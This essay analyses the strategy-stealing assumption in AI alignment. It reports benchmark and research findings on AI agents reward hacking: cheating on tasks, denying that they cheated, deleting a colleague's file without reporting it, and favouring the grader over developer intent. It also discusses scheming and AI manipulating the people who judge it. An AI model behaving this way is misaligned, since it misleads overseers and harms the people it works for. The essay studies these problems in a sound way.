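An AI that gathers resources for people has to do what they meant even when a shortcut would look just as good. Developers already have trouble with reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents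 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

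These results are encouraging about the alignment tax, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 behaved well on this measure and are also among the most capable models available. But the averages may hide weak spots. A model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. And none of the scenarios tests whether an agent would hand back power it had gained for its users when they asked.

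Models cheat much more often on some other tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity problems, and all of them cheated. Most denied it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest warning reduced this to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one.

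Kouremetis also found that cheating makes models look more capable than they are. Without a warning, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A developer who compared the pass rates of an honest model and a cheating one would overestimate the alignment tax, because some of the difference would come from cheating rather than ability.

An AI acting for a large group of people would probably be many agents working together, and how one agent behaves alone may not predict how the team behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. The rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of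 those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is another reason to prefer Christiano's version of strategy stealing to literal copying. If agents pick up bad habits from the examples they see, a group that trained its AI on a rival's successful methods might also teach it some of the rival's misconduct. Vaid's experiments involved cheating on tests, so extending them to larger strategies is only a guess.

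### Working for the grader

Low cheating rates don't show why a model behaves well. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will act identically to one whose goal is to score well with the grader, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

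Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

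A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Earlier in training, the gap was much smaller, at 40% and 24%. The late version did what the grader rewarded even when the people who built it wanted something else. This tendency also rose across 14 other coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

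A model like this would be poorly suited to managing anyone's resources under the strategy-stealing plan. It might manage them well while somebody was checking, then have no reason to continue once the checking stopped. People would also find it hard to check a strategy they couldn't follow, as in the situation Dai described. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model like this could do well on alignment tests for the wrong reason, so a low score for cheating can't rule out such a model. They also show GPT-5.5 recognizing that a choice between user and grader is a test, and siding with the user.

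However, the o3 versions had not been through the safety training models receive before release, and the results cover only a narrow set of coding tasks. They show that training for capability can push a model towards pleasing its grader, but not how much of this tendency remains in the models people use, or that removing it would make those models less capable.

### What caution has cost so far

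Two decisions in late 2026 give some idea of what developers will sacrifice for alignment. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

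GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the decision delayed customers' access to a new Astra model by a matter of weeks. That suggests the tax was bearable for a company whose main competitors were also running safety tests. It is weaker evidence about a contest with an unaligned AI, which wouldn't cancel anything for failing such a test. The decision also may not have delayed research, since a company can keep using a model internally that it doesn't sell.

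Anthropic accepted a delay at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

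If that estimate is right, people lose very little ground by being cautious for six weeks. In the earlier example, where resources double every year, a three-day delay would leave people with about 0.6% less, compared with 8% less for a six-week delay. But the estimate comes from a model of how AI research progresses, and it covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't measure how much influence Anthropic would lose to a particular rival or how much safer the next AI model would be. A pause that causes a three-day delay is worthwhile only if it makes the AI noticeably better aligned, and a much longer pause might be worthwhile if the alternative were to entrust people's share of the future to an AI that tries to satisfy its grader.

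## Goals that are easy to measure

An AI can do what its users ask and still shift the future towards some of their goals and away from others, if it is much better at some kinds of work than at the rest. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, imagines Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. The AI is far better at earning money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state.

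Pichai might give this AI a lot of power because it increases profits, without realizing that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realize this and do it anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. The AI in this story has no goals of its own and doesn't deceive anyone. Christiano has described a similar outcome for society as a whole, in which values that are easy to specify gradually displace the others.

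Even a moderate difference in growth rates adds up. If someone divides a fortune equally between two goals, and AI makes one half grow by 10% a year and the other by 2%, the slower-growing half falls from 50% of the total to about 2% in fifty years.

Starting with 99% of the world's resources doesn't protect people from this, because the competing goals belong to the same people. Hubinger therefore treats strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI, or of the method that trained it. He thinks this is more useful than Christiano's version if one AI, or many very similar ones, will do most of the world's work. In that case there may be no rival to copy, and it matters more whether the AI serves all of its users' goals equally well.

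### Putting a number on the difference

Hubinger's definition builds on an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who measured how good an action is by how few of the possible actions are at least as good. Hubinger extends this to a whole AI model by comparing it with an imaginary system called a quantilizer:

1. List the policies an AI could follow, give each a probability, and rank them by how well they serve some goal U.
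2. A q-quantilizer picks a policy at random from the top fraction q of this list. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, which is roughly like drawing ten policies at random and keeping the best.
3. Find the fraction q* at which the quantilizer serves the goal as well as the model M does. (Hubinger asks for the smallest such fraction, but a smaller fraction never does worse, so he must mean the largest.)
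4. The model's optimization power for that goal, in bits, is opt(M) = −log₂ q*.

An AI has 10 bits of optimization power for profit if it earns as much as a random pick from the top 1 in 1,024 policies, which is about as much as the best of 1,024 random attempts. If its advice on public policy is only as good as a random pick from the top 1 in 8, it has 3 bits for that goal.

A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of these numbers is small across all the goals people might really want an AI to pursue. The standard deviation of 10 bits and 3 bits is 3.5. It would be zero for a method that produced 6 bits on both goals.

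The measure compares an AI only with other ways of pursuing the same goal, so it can put easy and difficult goals on the same scale. Ending poverty is harder than selling more advertisements, but an AI could score 10 bits on both.

The measure covers only evenness, though, so an AI that was equally useless at everything would pass. Bits also have no fixed value in money or power. A difference of seven bits means that one search was 128 times as selective as the other, which might be worth a lot in one field and very little in another.

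Hubinger considers this definition very similar to his earlier "value-neutrality", which describes a training method that works equally well whatever goal it is given. He hoped that checking for value-neutrality would help researchers separate an AI's ability to plan from the goals it plans for, which would make alignment easier to verify. A critic doubted that planning and goals separate cleanly, and wondered whether value-neutral planning makes sense apart from the environment an AI acts in. I think this doubt is reasonable. Profit is easy to pursue partly because the economy already has prices and accounts, and no change in training would create equivalents for wisdom or kindness.

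### Complex goals and the choice of prior

To rank policies, the definition needs a prior, which assigns each policy a starting probability. Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives simple programs more weight than complicated ones. Commenters on his proposal found problems with this choice.

One commenter considered an algorithm that works equally well for any goal but must have its goal described in its code. A complicated goal makes the program longer, which lowers its prior probability and makes it seem to have more optimization power. If one goal takes 50 more bits to describe than another, that alone could add up to 50 bits to its score. The commenter proposed correcting for the length of the description, and Hubinger agreed. Someone else wasn't sure the higher score was a mistake, because an algorithm with one goal written into it isn't really compatible with strategy-stealing,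 even if a programmer could easily change the goal.

Another objection was that an enormous program can count as simple under the universal prior. Suppose someone in a universe with very simple laws writes down a policy in a prominent place. A short program can describe that universe and point to the place, so the policy counts as simple even if it fills trillions of pages. The scores of 10 and 3 bits therefore mean little until someone chooses a prior, and a different choice could widen or remove the gap between them.

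Another suggestion was to ask how easily people can redirect a system from one goal to another, and whether it stays equally powerful. This could be more practical, since developers already try to give the same model many different tasks.

### Earning first and spending later

One commenter asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell an AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. A careful user with no competitors could do that. Pichai would find it harder if a rival company gave its AI no such instruction. The AI's uneven ability across goals then acts like an alignment tax on some goals but not others.

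Christiano's plan suggests a better reply. Money is a flexible form of influence, so Pichai could let the AI earn as much as it can now and spend the profits on improving the world once AI is better at that.

But Christiano's AI has two jobs, to make money and to keep its user in control of it. Anyone can check profit by looking at a bank balance. Control is much harder to check, since a company could make record profits while its owner no longer understood its contracts or could no longer change its direction. An AI with 10 bits for profit and 3 bits for keeping its user in control would produce influence that is less flexible than it looks. Hubinger's problem is most serious for the strategy-stealing assumption in this case, because it affects how the AI gathers influence as well as how that influence is eventually used.

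### Organisations with targets

Christiano's list of failures includes a similar problem with institutions. People pursue most of their large goals through companies, governments and charities, which may also work better for goals that are easy to measure.

A school that wants high exam results can find out within a year whether a new teaching method works, then reward the teachers who use it or drop it if it fails. If the school instead wanted its pupils to become wise adults, it might have to wait thirty years to find out. If schools that focus on exams attract more pupils and money, education shifts towards exam results even if most parents care more about wisdom. People who value wisdom can't copy these schools' strategy, because they have no similarly quick way to measure it.

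Christiano worries less about institutions than about AI. One possible reason is in his 2013 essay, where he blamed the advantage of expansionist organizations on human limitations that he expected machines to overcome. An organization that relied on aligned AI could keep treating profit as only a means to something else, and its thousandth worker could have the same aims as its first.

Solving the problem with institutions therefore depends largely on solving the problem with AI. But an organization also has to know whether it is making progress. If AI systems can judge sales much better than wisdom, a school that wants its students to become wise adults is still at a disadvantage to a company that wants sales, even if the school's staff are completely loyal.

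### What AI can check and what it cannot

One reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven is that training by reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A computer can run a program or check a proof, but it might take years to find out whether a new research direction was the right choice.

AI has made great progress on tasks whose results can be checked. In November 2026, it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the proof and a study of how AI is speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry.

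AI models have shown the same strength in tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

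The results are weaker when a task calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR evaluations that include several such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

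In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their own project, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The researchers also point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers, so those tests could miss this weakness.

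Data from inside AI companies also fit this picture. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with figures from real work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may come from other features of office work, such as missing information and coordination with colleagues.

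### More code than software

The same problem arises outside the laboratory, in software development. A developer can quickly check whether code runs, but needs longer to find out whether the program is worth releasing and whether anyone will want it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They also made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but issued only 30% more releases.

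The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which.

To explain the falling gains, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is. If X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, output is

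(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if AI made the supply of code unlimited, output would rise by only 26%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a similar obstacle at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

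These studies are only indirect evidence for Hubinger's concern. They show that the stages people still perform hold back the whole process, but that might happen even if AI could perform those stages well. They also show how a measurable target can mislead an organization. A manager who counted commits would think that output had nearly tripled, when releases had grown by less than a third. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly warns that the recent growth in public coding activity doesn't show how much more usable software exists.

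### Whether the gap is closing

Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the transition to advanced AI, argues more broadly in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks with AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks.

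One piece of evidence is a benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, with more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and AI models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely the models' scores agree with the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also cites a test of research taste, where models design experiments and score better if they need less computing power to reach a result. Progress on that test sped up around the start of 2026.

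This is good evidence that AI is improving well beyond mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence about the goals that worry Hubinger, because every benchmark turns a task into something that people can score. A model that learns to agree with today's experts about philosophy will also learn their mistakes. Todd also cites a newspaper quiz in which readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time. This has a similar problem, because a reader's immediate preference is one of the easiest things to measure about a book.

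AI research requires a lot of judgement, but it may not be a better test of whether weak judgement holds AI back. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing some of the research. The models' weak judgement has evidently not prevented this, but people at Anthropic can still supply the judgement the models lack, and the index behind the estimate combines benchmark scores.

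Todd's steady delay and the growing chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe could both be real. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a constant two-year delay means that the longest tasks it can complete of one kind are always about a hundred times as long as those of the other. The difference in hours would therefore keep growing even though the delay stayed the same.

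People who start with a large majority could bear a two-year delay, though they would lose some of their share. Suppose resources double every year and an unaligned AI has an easily measured goal, while people's goals depend on work that AI learns to do two years later. Each group of people would then be a quarter as effective as an AI with the same resources. In the 99-to-1 case, this raises the limit on the AI's share from 1% to about 3.9%. The effect is larger for someone like Pichai, whose goals compete with one another. If two goals started with equal resources and only one was delayed, the delayed goal's share would fall from a half to a fifth.

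Pichai could correct that later by moving money from one goal to the other. But for those two years, his AI would be much better at carrying out irreversible decisions than at advising him whether to make them.

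## Leaving the decision to people's later judgement

Putting off an irreversible decision only makes sense if people's judgement will improve enough to outweigh what they lose by waiting. Suppose some people own a resource and are 60% confident that value A is the right thing to spend it on. If they spend it on A now, they get its full worth if they are right and nothing if they are wrong, so the expected worth is 0.6. If they wait, they lose 5% of the resource to rivals and have some chance r of finding the right value and acting on it, so waiting is worth 0.95 × r. That is 0.76 if r is 0.8, in which case they should wait, but 0.57 if r is 0.6, in which case they should act at once.

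In general, if people have confidence p in their best guess and would lose a fraction c of the resource by waiting, they should wait when r is greater than p/(1 − c). In this example the threshold is about 0.63. If r is 0.8, waiting is worthwhile as long as rivals take less than a quarter of the resource.

The value of r can be lower than 0.6, even though people who wait can always go back to A. An ideal reasoner never expects to judge worse after learning more, but real people lose interest, fall for bad arguments and join movements that forbid doubt, so their later judgement can be worse than their first guess. The strategy-stealing assumption is about keeping c small, while the second half of Christiano's plan depends on r.

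### A chain of people who each judge the near future

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how an AI could leave decisions to people's later judgement. The account is in the appendices, because the report is mainly about a different problem, which it illustrates with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Some of the AI's possible plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the camera still showed a diamond. The AI must have some grasp of the swap to predict what the camera will show, and the researchers want to train it to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

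The appendices suppose that researchers have solved this problem for plain factual questions. That doesn't immediately help with the distant future. "How good would the results of this plan be?" is not a plain factual question, and people today may lack the concepts to understand the answer. They might not know, for example, how to tell whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask each person only about things that person can judge:

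1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts what would happen to its user over the next day after each one.
2. The user asks questions about these predictions and picks the future person whose decisions they would trust most. Usually this is the user tomorrow, in whichever version of tomorrow went best. If the user would get dinner in one version and miss a meal in the other, they will probably pick the one who ate. They can also pick somebody else, for instance if they expect to die or think another person is wiser.
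3. That person picks the next one in the same way, and the process continues for a long time. Because these people are in the future, the AI has to predict whom they would pick.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Someone today may be unable to judge whether life in 2040 is going well. A person living in 2039 could judge that, and a person living in 2038 could judge whether the person in 2039 is worth listening to.

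The authors offer this as a sketch and point out several gaps. The future is uncertain, so each person really chooses between sets of possible successors, and it isn't obvious how to combine the successors' opinions. A later person might also find that there is nothing to eat and wish that the AI had acted differently the week before. The AI should take that complaint into account now, which makes the procedure much more complicated. The AI also has to answer questions such as what its user would say next week if it did one thing today and another tomorrow. The authors aren't sure that it is reasonable to ask this of an AI, though any system that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

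### Why the AI need not know what people will want

For the last step, Christiano and colleagues think the AI only needs to keep people safe, gather flexible influence for them, and use it once they have worked out what they want. They don't think it has to predict the opinions of someone thousands of links down the chain, which they don't expect any AI to do in detail.

A trustee who manages money for a six-year-old is in a similar position. The trustee doesn't know whether the child will become a nurse or a sculptor, but can be fairly sure that the child will want the money to be there. Likewise, whatever people at the end of the chain believe, they will be unhappy if they have lost all their power. The AI can compare plans by how much influence they leave to later people without knowing how they will use it.

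Having to reason about the long chain also puts an aligned AI at less of a disadvantage than it seems to, because an unaligned AI faces much the same problem. It has to gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for still later copies. The aligned AI must also understand what its users mean by "safe" and how they want to change over time. If no AI can gain influence over the distant future, an aligned AI's failure to do so doesn't put it behind the others.

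The authors expect good results if the AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, can reason about people at a basic level, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts. They also assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy doesn't interfere with gathering influence, and that people are content for AI to look after the basics, by today's moral standards, and otherwise wait. A footnote describes these last two assumptions as basically what Christiano means by strategy stealing. His 2019 statement was narrower and concerned only how much influence people could capture. Someone who thinks today's moral standards permit terrible suffering might refuse to wait even if they had plenty of influence.

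### Keeping the judges out of the world they judge

An AI that aims to satisfy future people could simply make them easy to satisfy, which might be much easier than making money for them in a competitive economy. The proposed safeguard is that nobody judges the world they themselves live in.

Suppose one plan leads to a world where people own almost nothing but are delighted, because the AI has changed what they care about. Another plan leads to a world where people have kept their wealth and are still unsure what they want. If the delighted people rated their own world, the first plan would win. If people from the second world rate the first world instead, using the AI's honest predictions, they will notice that its inhabitants own too little to act on whatever they decide. The AI gains nothing by making people in a world easier to please, since their pleasure doesn't count towards its score.

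The authors acknowledge that the judges might have different preferences from everyone in the world they are judging. The separation between the judges and the people they judge may also fail in practice. If a future is strange enough, the judges may have nothing to go on except whether its people seem happy, and then those people are in effect rating themselves. Short steps help because tomorrow is rarely that unfamiliar. Subtle manipulation needs a different defence, because it leaves nothing for a judge to notice.

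### Small errors over many steps

Each person in the chain might make a slightly bad choice of successor. Suppose every step has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters, errors are independent, and nobody repairs them. The chance that what matters is still preserved is then about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. With steps of one day, as in the paper's example, 1,000 steps take less than three years, and after ten years the chance would be under 3%. Keeping it at 90% for ten years would require a failure rate of at most about one step in 35,000.

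The result changes if people can repair their errors. Suppose a chain that has gone wrong has a 1% chance of recovering at each step. The chance that the chain is sound then levels off at about 91% as steps are added. Most everyday mistakes can be repaired, since people often notice a bad choice within days. The dangerous errors are those that stop people from noticing errors, such as joining a sect that punishes questions.

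Errors are also not always independent. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who breathe a slightly different mixture of gases and lose their reason so slowly that no single day looks wrong. Everyone breathing the same air would lose their judgement together. They recommend that the AI be cautious, keeping people in the conditions they are adapted to where it can, and perhaps making agreements with other AI systems to change things slowly. They see this as a general problem of rapid technological change, which people would face even if their AI were perfectly aligned.

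The authors give a similar reply to the worry as a whole. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions already depends on this "bucket brigade" of successive selves. An AI that acts on those choices adds no new kind of risk, and people can still be as careful about changing themselves as they are now. The authors say it is not at all clear that the process leads anywhere good. But later generations will be able to build any tools they like, including any AI that someone might have built in 2021, so it is hard to see who could work out what to do if they can't.

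This is a good answer to anyone who would rather build the right values into an AI at the start. Whoever picked those values would also be fallible, and would have only one chance to get them right. But the comparison with ordinary life is weaker in another way. Today, people who reach foolish conclusions tend to lose money, followers or wars to people who don't. An AI that keeps its users safe and wealthy whatever they conclude would remove this check.

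### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Christiano described aligned AI as one step towards "decoupling" deliberation from competition, so that the struggle for money and power does not affect what people conclude about their values. Competition, which includes building infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars, changes those who take part. It rewards communities that can win a fight, makes people hand decisions to whatever kind of AI is ready first, and spreads the ideologies that are best at spreading.

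Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who disagree about what the future should contain. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to pause economic growth as well as fighting, because otherwise whichever of them grew faster would have the advantage afterwards. The pause would also shift the balance of power, so whoever lost power would object. Alternatively, they could compete now and think later, as people sometimes do today, but years of struggle would change who they are.

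With aligned AI, Alice and Bob can each have AI systems earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe while they spend their own time deliberating. Eventually their personal efforts would make so little difference to the competition that they would lose nothing by staying out of it. But if the AI systems that compete best are unaligned ones that have competing as their goal, people would have to build those to keep up, and the future would reflect whatever values are easiest to give a machine.

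Christiano imagines people living ordinary lives while they deliberate. They would be less hungry and ill, but would go on talking, arguing and raising children, and would change themselves slowly even if they could become much smarter overnight. He thinks people have more reason to trust moral change that happens this way. He imagines this lasting at least ten years and perhaps a generation. When a commenter asked whether there would be that much time, Christiano conceded that there might not be, because people think so slowly compared with machines. His best guess was that early agreements would protect slow deliberators from falling far behind, though he thought this less likely than not.

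Another commenter doubted that people could stay out of the contest. Competition produces unfamiliar situations, partly because rivals try to surprise each other. If a rival invents a new kind of propaganda, Alice's AI may have to ask her whether she would be willing to use it too, and to answer she has to think about the conflict she was trying to avoid. The commenter expected people to be overwhelmed quickly unless something limited the competition.

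I think this is the most serious practical difficulty with the idea. The AI can keep its users out of the contest only while it can act without asking what they want, and it most needs to ask about the strangest decisions.

### What competition does for deliberation

Christiano describes three kinds of people who would normally lose influence over time. The first never think about what to do with their resources, the second belong to communities whose habits of argument lead to absurd conclusions, and the third are so careless that they will eventually build an unaligned AI or drive themselves mad. If deliberation and competition were perfectly separate, the first two kinds would keep their full share forever and might spend it on things nobody really likes. Christiano says he is glad that some bad habits of thought will probably die out, and he finds it a bit frightening to rely on people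 coming to their senses.

He suggests that careful people could apply some of the discipline themselves by looking for any choice that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorse it. Societies could also keep the safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live, or restrict what people can do until they have shown some competence. On balance, he still favours separation.

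He also worries that people will bargain too late or too hastily. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with all the power, and each thinks that half of it is worth 80% as much as the whole. Before they know who will win, both gain by agreeing to share, since a guaranteed 0.8 is better than an average of 0.5. Once Alice has won, she would lose 0.2 by sharing and gain nothing. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, the contest may be over before they reach an agreement, but if they rush, they may settle on terms that they wouldn't have chosen with more thought.

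One of Christiano's remedies is a minimal early agreement that neither side will look at the result until they have negotiated a better agreement. Another is to divide the resources long afterwards, according to a careful prediction of what the two sides would have agreed to before knowing the result. A stranger option is for the winner to simulate a world in which the loser won, so that neither can be sure who really won. He calls these ideas "pretty weird" and says he has no real story about how to cope with the problem, although it worries him less than persuasion does.

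### Dai's case against relying on it

Wei Dai asked whether people had ever deliberated well without competition. In Dai's view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match Europe's living standards. If so, whole societies might lose the habit of reasoning well without competition, and nobody knows how to prevent that.

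Dai suggested several ways this could happen. Beliefs are partly signals of loyalty and intelligence, so they may drift at random, as clothing fashions do. New technology can damage public argument without anyone intending it, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done. People also think and speak largely to gain status, allies and better careers. If AI systems take over the contest for those things, it is unclear what will motivate people to reason carefully, or at all.

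Christiano saw the disagreement as a matter of degree and knew of little evidence that societies decline permanently. Dai agreed that direct evidence is scarce, because nobody can observe the far future, but pointed to severe decline in the present. Dai's examples included personal attacks in local policy debates and a once-trusted acquaintance who feared that a COVID vaccine would kill Dai. These examples are weak evidence about what would happen over centuries. The absence of a known permanent collapse is also weak evidence, because no society has yet lived without competition.

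Dai thought bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed people would lose about 10% of that value through easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the easy failures but would do little about the hard ones.

In the example at the start of this section, Christiano guesses that r is about 0.8, so waiting is worth 0.76. Dai guesses that it is below 0.5, so waiting is worth less than 0.475 and acting now looks better. On Christiano's figures, removing competition also loses about five percentage points, so separation is worthwhile if competition would otherwise distort people's values by more than that.

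But Dai's pessimism doesn't really support acting now. One failure Dai fears is that people will be talked into bad ideas and then ask their AI to make those ideas permanent, and anyone who commits everything to value A today runs this risk. The 60% confidence would be suspect too, since it came from the same unreliable reasoning. Christiano also thinks the ability to lock in a mistaken view is the main cause of the easy failures. He would restrict some binding commitments that AI might make possible, and he doesn't think dictators are the main danger, because a worldwide democracy could lock in a mistake too. A low r is therefore a reason to improve deliberation and delay commitments. Dai complained that almost nobody was working on this, for example by studying what should count as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it.

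### Handing over the risks but not the values

A catastrophe could interrupt people while they are still deciding what they want. To address this problem, Ryan Greenblatt proposes in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that AI systems do virtually all the work of managing dangers, including rival AI projects and engineered diseases, and of building more capable and better-aligned successors. People would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of the wider universe.

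Greenblatt wants these AI systems to gain and keep flexible influence and resources that they will hand back to people, which is very close to what Christiano asked of an aligned AI in 2019. An AI could instead pursue good outcomes directly, perhaps by working out what humanity would want if it were wiser. Greenblatt considers this substantially worse by default because it adds difficulties and risks, whereas a corrigible AI keeps people's options open.

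Risks and values cannot be cleanly separated. An AI trying to prevent a catastrophe might have to lobby a government, and someone would then have to decide how persuasive it may be. The answer might change if a rival project's AI were already using superhuman persuasion. The AI would also have to apply ideas such as "manipulation" to machines far more capable than any that exist today, and people with different values might apply them differently. Greenblatt accepts that making these judgements could lose some value, but hopes that it is much easier than settling what people would ultimately want.

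The first AI systems in charge would not have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they could keep improving their own alignment and judgement and pass the improvements on to their successors. Greenblatt calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". The idea extends Christiano's argument that a corrigible AI helps to correct its own flaws, but it requires more than corrigibility, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could still cause a disaster. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

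Greenblatt thinks that, given a good start, the AI systems have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks. They might need only about a month's lead over less careful rivals. The estimate doesn't include the chance of getting that good start. If that chance were 50% and a bad start meant failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45%. Success would only bring people safely to the point where they can decide. Whether they would then decide well is a separate question, on which Christiano and Dai disagreed.

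### What a good start requires

A good start requires AI systems that don't scheme, or secretly work against the people they serve. Greenblatt mostly leaves this problem for separate treatment, but thinks it would probably account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. The systems must also stay corrigible, be wise enough to reason well with little or no feedback, and do honest, competent work on confusing questions where people can't check the answers.

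All this has to last through a great deal of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps fifty times human speed for months, so each would do the equivalent of a decade or two of thinking. Over that time they might drift from their original aims or convince one another of something false. This is the same problem of accumulating error that arises with a chain of people.

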